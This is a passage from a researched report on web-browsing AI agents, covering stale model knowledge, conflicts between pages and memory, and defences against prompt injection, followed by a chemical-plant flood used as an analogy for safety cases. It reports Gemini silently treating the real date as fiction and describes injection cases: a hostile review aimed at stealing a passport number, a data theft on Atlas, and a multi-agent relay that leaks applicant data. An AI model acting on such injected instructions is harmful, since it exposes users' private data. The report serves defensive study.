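They did not fully fix it. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, tested the released model and described the results in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but in its reasoning the model treated that date as the future, the newsletter as fiction and GPT-5 as an invented product. It then returned the edits Blair had asked for without mentioning any of this.

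*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes similar reasoning in February 2026 with search on. Asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini 3 Pro found news from 2026 and reasoned that it looked like satire or an alternate reality, but still gave the right name. According to the post, the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer but spent a lot of time treating the present as a hypothetical.

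These transcripts come from a few users, so they can't show how common the problem was, only that it could persist despite both remedies. Blair suspected that Google had trained the model so heavily on tests that it mistook ordinary requests for them. A commenter on the February post wondered whether training against prompt injection was the cause, but neither offered direct evidence.

The failure can also affect what an agent does. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding agent describes accepting its offer to add references to a website. Every link it added was broken, and the agent's explanation was that it had treated 2026 as a future date. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user working links. Users had reported a similar difference with the previous model in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. The app gave the correct date, but the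 version in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, did not. A company that builds its own agent should therefore not assume that the agent will behave like the consumer app.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025. A single date is only a rough guide, because a model's knowledge ends at different times for different subjects.

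*Dated Data* (2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date when its knowledge of that source actually ends, and finds that this often differs greatly from the reported cutoff. In the paper's example, someone asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, but the model's knowledge of the tax code stops at 2022. One cause is that a new Common Crawl snapshot contains a lot of old text, since the crawler collects pages regardless of when they were written. Another is that the software for removing duplicates from training data is imperfect, so old versions of a document can outnumber the newest one.

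*LLMLagBench* (2025) measured models' knowledge cutoffs by asking about dated events. It found several partial cutoffs within a single model, because developers add knowledge in more than one phase of training. The cutoffs developers declared could be wrong by months or even years. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that models can know about events up to a few months after their stated cutoff, and recommends treating the release date as the only strict upper bound.

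A model may answer with an old fact even when its training data contain the new one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models on questions about who holds a position. The researchers selected cases where a model named the previous holder even though they could show it had also learned the new one. Putting a date at the start of the prompt produced the newer answer in 61 to 81% of those cases. The researchers needed to know the right answers to find these cases, so an operator can't use their method to tell which of an agent's answers need the same correction.

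### When a page contradicts memory

A browsing agent's answer draws on the pages in its context and on what the model learned in training, which researchers often call its memory. When the two conflict, no fixed rule determines which prevails. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two older experiments with very different results. In one, researchers swapped a name in a passage, and models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time. In the other, a fluent passage was written to support a false answer, and models followed the text 96% of the time. *Three Regimes* attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. This is a problem for an agent on the open web, where anyone can now easily produce fluent text, while a real price change may appear only as a number in a table.

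Telling a model which source to use helps only partly. *Task Matters* (2025) tested models on some tasks that required only a supplied passage and others that required only the model's own knowledge. Performance fell on both kinds when the two sources conflicted. In *Three Regimes*, GPT-5.2's score on tasks that required its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when it was also given a plausible passage contradicting that knowledge.

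More reasoning can make a model less likely to accept a new fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a model trained on new "facts", some of them absurd, such as Swedish being the official language of Japan. In some cases, the model gave the new answer when it replied directly, but when it reasoned first, it recalled the new fact, labelled it "fictional" and went back to the old one. Although the 2026 news given to Gemini was true, its reasoning about that news looks much the same.

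*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures for commercial products. Over 14 days in February 2026, six chatbots each answered 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC reporting. They got 88.1% right. Three AI judges then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 123 of them, about 1% of all answers, the chatbot had found the evidence but overridden it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. This accounted for 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, against 6 to 10% for the others. But Gemini 3 Pro made few errors overall, so that share works out to only about 28 of its 2,100 answers.

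Chatbots therefore seem to rarely reject good evidence outright when search works. Over 70% of the errors came from failing to find the right page. On the questions about the US and Canada, switching search off lowered the chatbots' scores by 31 to 46 percentage points.

An agent can also have a search tool and not use it. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked ChatGPT about the capture, and ChatGPT answered that it hadn't happened. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. OpenAI had probably not retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames inconsistent decisions about when to search.

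### Outdated pages among current ones

Searching has its own problem, because the web keeps old pages. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, measured how much these old pages matter. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, found sentences in which a fact had changed, and turned them into 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. They tested three open models on a sample of 10,000 questions.

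Each model received passages, each with the date it was last changed. The prompt also included the current date and an instruction to prefer the newest information. The table compares two sets of four passages, each with one passage that contains the current answer. In the first set, the other three cover a similar topic but don't contain the answer. In the second, an outdated passage replaces one of those three. The models declined to answer the remaining questions.

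| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7% | 80.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% | 68.5% | 5.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 76.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

A single outdated passage at least tripled the rate of wrong answers, even though the correct answer was also present with a later date. Outdated passages alone did more harm than no relevant passage, because the models answered confidently where they would otherwise have admitted uncertainty.

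The obvious remedies were disappointing. When the search engine favoured newer documents, the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, from 87% to 70%. Putting the newest passage first helped Llama 70B but badly hurt Qwen. The tested models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the largest performed best, so a current commercial agent would probably do better. The test was also unusual because the outdated passages were earlier versions of the same articles, so they closely resembled the current ones.

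Later work suggests why a model might rely on an old page over a newer one. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) found that models often repeat an outdated fact even when the correction is in the same context, and that a correction works better if it names the question it bears on. A model could therefore rely on an old page titled "How much does a permit cost?" over a new one titled "Revised schedule of charges". *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that repeating evidence also sways models, though less so when the documents they are given already disagree. This could favor old prices, which tend to have many copies.

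### A fee that changed in July

Suppose a model's training data end in January 2026, and that December a user asks an agent that uses the model to renew a parking permit and pay the fee. The council raised the fee from £80 to £95 in July. It announced the rise in November 2025, so the model may have learned the correct fee in training. But if the training data didn't include the announcement, or if hundreds of older pages outweighed it, the model will still give the fee as £80.

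| | Page is right (£95) | Page is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory is right (£95) | Pay £95, after the usual check on who receives the money. | Do not pay on the strength of this page. Look for the council's current list of charges, and ask the user if it can't be found. |
| Memory is wrong (£80) | Accept the new fee once the council's own site confirms it, and pay £95. | If the page is an old one showing £80, find a dated source before paying. If it shows an invented fee, do not pay, and tell the user. |

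The agent can't tell which cell it is in, only whether the page agrees with its memory. The two agree when both are right, but also when both date from before July. In the second case, an agent that checks the page against its memory would take the match as confirmation and underpay. A mismatch can mean either that the council has raised the fee or that a fraudster has made one up.

Better evidence comes from outside both. The most useful is probably the date a fee takes effect: "from 1 July 2026" on the council's own page settles the matter, while "2025/26 charges" on the same site shows that the page is old. A web address printed on the user's renewal letter is also much safer than one from an advertisement or a search result. A second source helps if it is independent, such as the minutes of the meeting that approved the rise, but ten websites that copied the old fee from one another count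 as only one source. Before paying, the agent can compare the payee's name with the council's.

Memory is still useful for judging whether a quoted fee is plausible. A model that remembers a fee of £80 can recognise £95 as an ordinary increase and £400 as a reason to stop and ask. But it can't establish from memory alone that the fee is still £80.

### Whether resistance to hostile pages costs true news

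An agent that distrusts pages more will presumably accept fewer false ones, but it may also reject more true ones. This may have happened when Perplexity denied that Maduro had been captured and said that sensational claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, such a flag can lead the system to use less computation and answer from stale data.

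Suzgun and colleagues also asked four of the chatbots questions that contained a false detail. Gemini 3 Pro, the model most prone to overriding good evidence, accepted only 20% of these details, the lowest rate of the four, whereas GPT-5 accepted 64%. Both results would follow if Gemini gave more weight to its prior knowledge. This is only a hint, because it rests on one model among four and the false details were in the user's questions, not on web pages.

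*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) measures this more directly. The study recorded models' answers to a set of questions, then had either a user or another source assert a different answer, which was correct in half the cases. Models that gave way less to users also revised their answers less in response to other information, with a correlation of 0.90 among open models. Such tests can confuse bare disagreement ("are you sure?") with new evidence, such as a reference note. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates the two and warns that training a model to resist the first can also make it resist the second.

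Other experiments found that warnings caused little or no loss of accuracy. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a one-sentence warning that extra information may be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 28 percentage points when every agent in a debate had read a false passage. With a true passage or none, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, which could be chance. *FutureBench* (2026) tested a stronger warning, which said that a passage might be misleading and that models should put their own knowledge first. For events before the models' cutoffs, every model adopted fewer false answers, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. One other comparison in the same paper showed a loss of 2.5 points.

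The *FutureBench* result is good news for questions that a model could answer from memory, since preferring memory does little harm when memory is right. With the parking fee, the same instruction would lead the model to choose £80 over the figure on the council's own page, so the errors should appear mainly on facts that have changed since training.

*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) comes closer to that case. It briefed a model on the tactics of misinformation and tested it on claims about events after its cutoff. As the title indicates, the briefing improved the model's judgement without making it generally cynical. But the final set had 240 false claims and only 40 true ones, so even if a model rejected none of the true claims, its real rate of wrongful rejection could be as high as about 7%.

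None of these experiments trained a browsing agent against prompt injection and then counted the true pages it rejected. The claim that such training makes agents reject true news is therefore an inference, and there is a reason to doubt it. An agent can resist an injection by refusing to follow a page's orders while still believing its prices. The distinction is less clear when the attack is a false fact. A fake council site that charges £140 need not contain any order, and only an agent that doubts the figure will resist it. A developer could measure whether a new defence makes agents reject true news by testing it on two sets of pages, one with invented changes and one with real changes from after the cutoff, and reporting both error rates.

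Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may revert to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts. For work in invented settings, the guide suggests telling the model to treat the supplied text as the limit of truth. An operator who used that instruction to stop an agent from doubting the date would create the opposite risk, because on the live web it would also tell the agent to believe the fake council site.

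### Why the gap grows while nobody touches the system

Based on its stated cutoff of January 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's knowledge was ten months out of date when Google released it and 14 months out of date when Google withdrew the preview version on 26 March 2026. Moving to a newer model doesn't necessarily help, since Google gave the same cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Pro that month.

Facts go out of date at different speeds. A model's knowledge of a country's capital will probably stay correct for decades, but its knowledge of hotel prices may be out of date within a week. *RealFactBench* (2025) gives a rough idea of the overall effect. GPT-4o correctly judged 70.07% of claims from before 2024, but only 48.74% of claims from after 2025. Some of that drop may be because the later claims were harder.

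Written instructions can also go out of date. Google's suggested wording for Gemini 3 Flash includes a reminder of the current year. It originally read "Remember it is 2025 this year", and by September 2026 the version copied in Tabbit's *Google官方 结构化提示与Agent工作流* read 2026. A company that pasted the original sentence into its agent's instructions in December 2025 and never updated it would have been giving the agent the wrong year within weeks. Tabbit advises developers to have their software fill in the year each time the agent runs.

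The right amount of suspicion also changes with a model's age. Let *c* be the chance that a fee has changed since the cutoff, and *f* the chance that a page shows an invented fee. If the page disagrees with a memory that was correct at the cutoff, the odds that the fee has really changed are roughly

*c(1 − f) : f*

Suppose that such fees change every two years on average, at random times, and that one page in a thousand shows an invented one. One month after the cutoff, *c* is about 4%, and the odds are about 40 to 1 in favour of a real change. After eleven months, *c* is about 37%, and the odds are about 370 to 1. The numbers are made up, but the older the model, the less a surprising page should count as a sign of fraud. A level of distrust that suited the agent at release will make it reject too many true pages a year later.

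Even when a change is very likely real, the agent needs to confirm the payee before paying. Fraudsters choose pages where people spend money, and if one such page in twenty were false, the odds after eleven months would fall to about 7 to 1 in favor of a real change.

An operator can track the gap between a model's knowledge and the current world with a small monthly test built from recently changed facts. The test should include tasks that depend on a change without mentioning it. An agent might give a permit's new fee when asked for it but pay the old one when told to renew the permit, and a user who wants the renewal won't think to ask whether the fee has gone up. *BlindToChange* (2026) uses this approach for deaths and changes of office after a model's cutoff, with both direct and indirect questions.

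## Limiting what a page can reach: separated sites and stored copies

An agent relies on the model's judgement when it encounters a hostile page, a story about itself or an outdated fee, and that judgement sometimes fails. Developers can limit the damage by restricting which pages the agent can read, where it can act and what it can send out. Browsers have long restricted ordinary web pages in this way, but several AI browsers have let their agents bypass these restrictions.

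### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one website from reading another's data. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol (http or https), host name and port number. If a user has a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's site in another, the browser won't let code on the attacker's page read or change the bank's page. The user can still copy an account number from one tab and paste it into the other, because the policy restricts only the code on web pages.

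An agent can read pages as the signed-in user sees them and then type on another site. If an instruction injected through a hostile page takes control of the agent, it can therefore move data between sites, which the page's own code could not do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington conclude that in a browser with such an agent, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

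The researchers tested seven products in late January and early February 2026: Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI mode and Perplexity Comet. They built small test pages on two domains. One page said that someone called Alice likes cats, and a frame inside it, loaded from the other domain, said that she likes horses. They then asked each agent about Alice's favourite animals. If it mentioned horses, it had read the frame. One success counted as a yes, and the researchers tried at least three times before recording a no. Each yes is therefore firm, but different wording might have turned a no into a yes.

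The four products whose agents read such frames (Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet) could also type into a page when the user asked. An attacker needs both abilities to move data from one site to another. Brave, Edge and Firefox neither read such frames nor typed into pages, although Copilot in Edge read other open tabs without asking permission. Atlas and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the page displayed as dots.

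The researchers completed a data theft only on Atlas, using a simplified injection on their own test pages. Claude, Comet and Chrome refused to follow instructions on the page. The researchers had not tried to write a sophisticated injection, so the refusals show little about how those three would fare against a skilled attacker.

Atlas, Chrome and Comet also carried information from earlier chats into later ones, which creates a risk even without injection. For example, a user might visit a fake bank site that lists a fraudster's phone number. The agent may recognise the site as fake at the time, but when the user asks for the bank's number weeks later, it may retrieve the fraudster's number from its history.

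The researchers gave all the vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox had not replied by publication. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That was true, but the researchers were studying what the browser would still prevent after an injection had worked, and they found that Atlas would prevent very little.

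Roesner and Kohlbrenner propose running a separate agent for each origin, recording the source of every piece of information, limiting what passes between origins, and reserving some sensitive actions for a human. They also want vendors to agree on common standards. Until then, they recommend that people avoid agentic browsers. The products have changed since early 2026, so the count of four out of seven may be out of date.

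Agents also leak data when nobody is attacking them. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a page and type the summary into a box on it. If the page contains a frame from another site, the summary may include the frame's private contents, and typing it into the box reveals them to the outer page. They tested five AI browsers and found such leaks both with and without an attacker. Their fix, SOPGuard, labels data with the site it came from and asks the user before the agent writes it on a different site. It eliminated the leaks in their tests and made tasks take 2 to 6% longer.

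### Chrome's site limits, confirmations and signed-out browsing

Asking the user about every transfer between sites would be tiresome, because many ordinary tasks need such transfers. An agent might collect ingredients from a recipe site and add them to a basket on a supermarket's site. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google tries to allow transfers like this while blocking others. For each task, Chrome keeps one list of sites that the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The recipe site would go on the first list and the supermarket's site on the second. Chrome doesn't pass frames from unlisted sites to the model, which excludes most advertisements.

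When the agent tries to open a new site, a separate model decides whether the site is relevant to the task. This model receives a description of the proposed action but none of the page's text, so an injection can't reach it directly. The model can still make mistakes, and an attacker could presumably choose a web address that sounds relevant.

The hotel review tells AI agents to enter the guest's passport number on another site. Chrome's design would stop this, however persuasive the review was, as long as the second model classified the other site as unrelated to booking a hotel. But a review could instead tell the agent to post the number as a public question on the booking site itself. A list of permitted sites would not prevent this, because the agent needs to type on the booking site to do its job.

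Parker says Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act. This may explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found a month or two later that Chrome was reading frames from other sites.

Chrome also asks the user to confirm certain steps. It asks before the agent visits a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" for permission. The wording is less firm because recognising that a click is about to spend money is harder for software than checking an address against a list. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google can also update fixed rules by changing a configuration, which is faster than retraining a model.

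Confirmation works only if the user reads the request and can tell that something is wrong. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research showing that people often miss warnings or click through them, especially when there are many. An employee would probably stop at a request to pay £900 to an unknown company, but might approve $3 for a software licence, the sum the fake documentation site asked for.

Some risks disappear if the agent browses without the user's accounts. Atlas's agent mode could load the generic version of a page, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner had to switch it to a "logged in" setting before it would load personalised pages. The setting then stayed on, so a user who needed it once might forget to turn it off. A signed-out agent has no mailbox to search and no saved card to charge. It can compare hotel prices but can't change an existing reservation. It can still leak anything the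 user typed into the request, including a passport number.

### Stored pages in place of live ones

Fetching a live page also sends information to whoever runs the site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a URL can contain data as well as a destination. If a prompt injection causes an agent to open a URL with the user's email address added to it, the site's owner can read the email address in the server logs. The user may not notice, because the agent might load the URL in the background as an image.

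OpenAI's software lets an agent open an address automatically only if an independent crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. OpenAI considered allowing only well-known sites but decided against it, because a trusted site can redirect visitors elsewhere and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to ignore them. Chrome has a similar check on addresses that its model writes. Both checks make it hard to put a secret into an address, but the site still receives a request, and an attacker who owns many public pages could learn something from which ones the agent opens.

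OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional setting that limits browsing to copies of pages that OpenAI has already saved, so no live request leaves its network. OpenAI launched the setting for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. Willison had earlier described the danger of combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode, which targets the last of these.

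Besides live browsing, Lockdown Mode disables agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and it stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*. Users can still upload files, and ChatGPT's memory works as before. In workspaces that a company manages, connected apps stay available unless an administrator restricts them, so data may still leave through an app that can send messages. OpenAI says the setting substantially reduces the risk of data theft but does not guarantee to prevent it.

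The setting also does not remove hostile text. The help page warns that cached pages and uploaded files can contain injections, which may still change ChatGPT's behaviour or make an answer wrong. A copy can preserve an attack after the live site has removed it, and about a third of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues rechecked had been removed. A copy may also differ from what people see, because the site may have served the crawler a different version.

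By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, searches an index of stored pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI's documentation says this reduces exposure to injections but advises users to treat the results as untrusted anyway. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a compromise that OpenAI added in June, which lets Codex run live searches but open only addresses that OpenAI's server has approved. Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access, so a company that uses both has to configure them separately.

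Stored pages also make tests repeatable, but only while the copies stay the same. A company that uses OpenAI's index does not control when OpenAI refreshes it.

Stored copies are most useful for tasks that only require reading. A coding agent can often work from last week's documentation, but a hotel-booking agent has to check tonight's prices and submit a form. ChatGPT can't do either of these in Lockdown Mode. The company could split the job, with one model reading reviews and another part of the system making the booking. Information-flow designs develop this idea much further.

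### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates deciding what to do from reading untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model, the planner, receives only the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program to carry out the request. A second model reads untrusted text for the program, for example to extract a price, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

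For the booking agent, the program might fetch a list of hotels, have the second model extract each one's price and rating, choose the best-rated hotel under £200, and send the employee's details to it. The hostile review reaches only the second model. It could make that model return a false rating, which might lead the program to choose a worse hotel, but it can't add a step to the program. If the second model also extracts the address to which the program sends the booking details, the review could replace that address. The software records that the address came from untrusted text, so a rule can stop the program from sending the passport number there.

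*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections and completed a comparable share of tasks on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents with tools such as email and calendars. The design suits those tools because their effects are known before the planner writes its program. On a website, a click might open a menu or delete an account, and the planner has to write its program without access to the page.

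In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in many possible situations, such as when a cookie banner appears. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. On a test of everyday computer tasks, their design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could also make an advertisement look like a cookie banner, making the agent follow a branch that the planner had written for a harmless purpose.

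In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoided the loss by giving the planner a manual for each website. They listed every operation the site offered, documented the rules for using it, and wrote code for operations available only through the site's buttons. Their agent, Baya, completed 77.8% of 581 tasks. An ordinary agent with access to both the sites' programming interfaces and a browser completed 66.7%, and one with only a browser completed 55.1%. In a separate security test, no injection succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% and 25.5% succeeded against the other two.

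Baya took more than five minutes per task on average, compared with about a minute and a half for the ordinary agent with both kinds of access. People also had to prepare each website by hand, and a redesign could presumably break some of that work. The design is reasonable for a company that books through the same three sites every day, but Baya can't use a site that nobody has prepared. It also can't carry out requests such as "do whatever my boss's email says", since the planner would need to read the email first.

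### Hiding the parts that strangers wrote

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) let the agent see the page but replace reviews, comments and advertisements with labelled blanks. If the agent needs information from a blank, it asks a separate model, which can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. The agent can learn that a hotel's latest review gave it two stars, but an answer in one of these forms can't contain an instruction. In their tests, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without masking, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

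Someone has to mark which parts of a page strangers wrote. This took only 15 to 30 rules per site for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. An automatic method that looked at the page's structure without reading its text largely agreed with the human labels. The method depends on the site's owner being honest, so it gives no protection against a fake council site.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds labels for who may read each piece of information. The user lists trusted websites, and those sites' operators mark untrusted and private content. SPIDES initially hides both kinds from the agent, which can ask to see them. Once the agent has read something untrusted, it needs the user's approval before it clicks or submits anything on a trusted site.

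To test this, the researchers built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which a model that read an attacker's instruction always did exactly what the attacker wanted. SPIDES still blocked every attack with all five models. Between 53 and 73% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, largely because it checks only transfers between sites and many attacks stayed within a single site. Against content masking, 5 to 7% succeeded, all by supplying false data, and the test included only six scenarios of that kind.

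The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that each model completed, worked out from the researchers' separate figures for two groups of tasks.

| Model | No defence | Content masking | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 68% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 43% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 58% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 49% | 67% |

Three of the models scored 5 to 11 percentage points lower with SPIDES. Opus 5.5 scored higher with it because Anthropic's safety classifiers had blocked some of its responses to attachments that contained passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid those attachments from the main model. Content masking did much worse here than in its own tests, partly because its replies can't include free text, which an agent needs to copy a paragraph from one site to another.

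SPIDES also roughly doubled the price of a task and required an average of 1.84 user approvals per completed task. The researchers assumed an ideal user who always spots a harmful request. Real users would approve some harmful requests, so the attack success rate in practice would also depend on how often they did so.

These zeros have a different basis from Anthropic's zero in 129 scenarios, which a better attack might raise. The SPIDES result assumes that the model has already failed, so a more persuasive injection changes nothing if the labels are correct and the software follows its rules. An assurance case could therefore make a much stronger claim, but it would have to justify the labels, the list of trusted sites and the code. Websites do not currently supply such labels, and the researchers tested on sites whose labels were perfect.

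Connecting protected agents can also undo their protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each running CaMeL without additional rules, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applications. The first two agents safely handled a hostile instruction in the database as data. But the second included it in a message to the third, which treated the message as a request from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. In a wider set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never when the agents passed untrusted data to one another through a separate channel. A company whose booking agent reports to an expenses agent would need that separate channel.

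### False stories and old facts

All these designs control what a page can make an agent do, but none checks whether the page is true. Chow and colleagues explicitly leave misinformation out of scope. A label can show that the council wrote a page, but the page may be two years old. A planner that never sees search results can't be distracted by a joke about its surname, but the model that reads those results can still put the joke into an answer.

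Some of these limits can make outdated knowledge worse. If the council raises the parking fee from £80 to £95 in July, a copy of its page stored in June will still show £80. A planner that works only from the user's request must rely on memory for anything it writes into the program. If it writes "pay £80", the planner may never receive the new fee from the council's page. Baya can repair a program that fails, but a payment of the wrong amount might go through without an error. A safer program would read the fee from the council's page and ask the user to approve the amount.

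| Limit | Hostile pages | Pages about the model | Outdated knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of permitted sites | Block actions on sites outside the task, but not attacks within a permitted site | Little effect, since a permitted site can carry the story | No help, and may exclude a page with the current fact |
| Confirmation by the user | Stops a harmful payment or message if the user notices | No effect on answers | Catches an old fee only if the user knows the new one |
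| Browsing without accounts | Protects accounts, but not data in the user's request | No effect | No effect |
| Stored copies | Stop page requests from carrying data out, but may contain hostile text | Leave out stories newer than the copy and keep older ones, even if the site has corrected them | Can make it worse |
| Planning before reading | Stops pages from adding actions, but not from supplying false data | A story can distort an answer but can't add actions | The planner may write an old fact into the program |
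| Hiding and labelling text | Keeps strangers' instructions from the agent, or requires approval after it reads them | Hides users' posts, but not articles by a trusted site's owner | No help, since an old page can carry a trusted label |

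## How chemical plants and driverless cars are assured in surroundings no one controls

Chemical companies and operators of driverless cars have to argue that their systems are safe in conditions they don't control, such as the weather and the streets. A chemical fire in Texas in 2017 and a power cut in San Francisco in 2025 exposed weaknesses in how two companies had made that argument, and some of those weaknesses also apply to agents that browse the web.

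### The flood that nobody at Crosby expected

Arkema's plant at Crosby, Texas, makes organic peroxides, which other factories use to make plastics. These chemicals slowly decompose and give off heat. Above a certain temperature the heat speeds up the decomposition, and the chemicals can catch fire. In 2017 the plant kept about 367,000 pounds of them in seven refrigerated warehouses.

That August, Hurricane Harvey stalled over the region and dropped more than 39 inches of rain on the plant in a few days. Floodwater knocked out the power and the refrigeration. Workers moved the peroxides into nine refrigerated trailers and then had to leave. Three trailers caught fire, and emergency crews later burned the other six on purpose. Because of the accident, 21 people sought medical attention and more than 200 residents were kept from their homes for a week, according to *Organic Peroxide Decomposition,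 Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB).

Engineers usually deal with weather by choosing a design-basis event, the severity that a plant must withstand. For floods, they choose it from records of past water levels. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any one year, and a "500-year flood" has a 0.2% chance. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of at least one such flood in *n* years is

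*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

The Crosby site had been running for 57 years. Over that time, the chance of a 500-year flood was 11%, much higher than the name suggests.

CSB found no single design basis for floods at the Crosby plant. The staff relied on memory instead. Some had worked there for 40 years, and none could recall more than about two feet of water. They expected 40 inches of rain to bring one or two feet. Harvey brought almost exactly that much rain, but the water rose to more than five feet in places. Long-serving employees named Tropical Storm Allison, in 2001, as the worst earlier flood. But Allison's heaviest two-day rainfall near the plant was only 2.7 inches, compared with 23 inches in a 1994 storm.

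The official flood map of 1996 put nearly all of Arkema's site outside the 500-year floodplain, but the 2007 map put the warehouses inside the 100-year floodplain. Arkema never included the new map in its safety reviews. Companies may not see a revised map as a reason for a management-of-change review, because nothing at the plant has changed. Arkema's insurer pointed out the flood risk again in September 2016, but the plant manager who met the insurer's engineers retired a few months later, and the interim manager did not know about their report.

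Arkema called the flooding "unprecedented" and the situation unforeseeable, according to Good Morning America. This is partly fair, because Harvey's floodwater rose more than two feet above the 500-year level, and the CSB thought the plant's safeguards would probably have been enough for a 100-year flood. Following the usual guidance would not have protected the plant either.

| Level at the plant | Elevation |
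|---|---|
| 100-year flood | 52 feet |
| Minimum for equipment under the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for new buildings | 54 feet |
| Harvey's floodwater | about 54.5 feet |
| Minimum under the Environmental Protection Agency's rule for its own critical buildings | 55 feet |

Any design basis leaves out some floods, and the records behind it can be misleading. The gauge nearest the plant had recorded three 100-year floods since 1994. Even excluding one of them, a true chance of 1% a year would produce two or more in 23 years only about 2% of the time, so the official 100-year flood levels were probably too low.

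### Four credits and one flood

In 2013 a team at Crosby studied what would happen if the warehouses lost power. It rated the risk as intolerable without safeguards. The team then credited the plant's emergency generators with two levels of risk reduction, its liquid nitrogen cooling system with one, and the option of moving the peroxides to another cold building or trailer with one. With these four levels, the team rated the risk as tolerable, so it recommended nothing more. The study also covered compressor failures and refrigerant leaks, but it recorded no risk from flooding.

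Under the chemical industry's rules and Arkema's own policy, a safeguard earns credit only if it works regardless of what caused the problem and whether the other safeguards have failed. The four credits may have been fair for a power failure caused by a broken cable, but none was valid for Harvey's flood. The water reached the main transformers at about 2 a.m. on 28 August. The generators started automatically, but the rising water forced workers to turn them off, and it covered the nitrogen pipes. Forklifts and trucks began to fail, so workers could not move three trailers to higher ground. Water got into the trailers' fuel tanks, and these were the three that caught fire.

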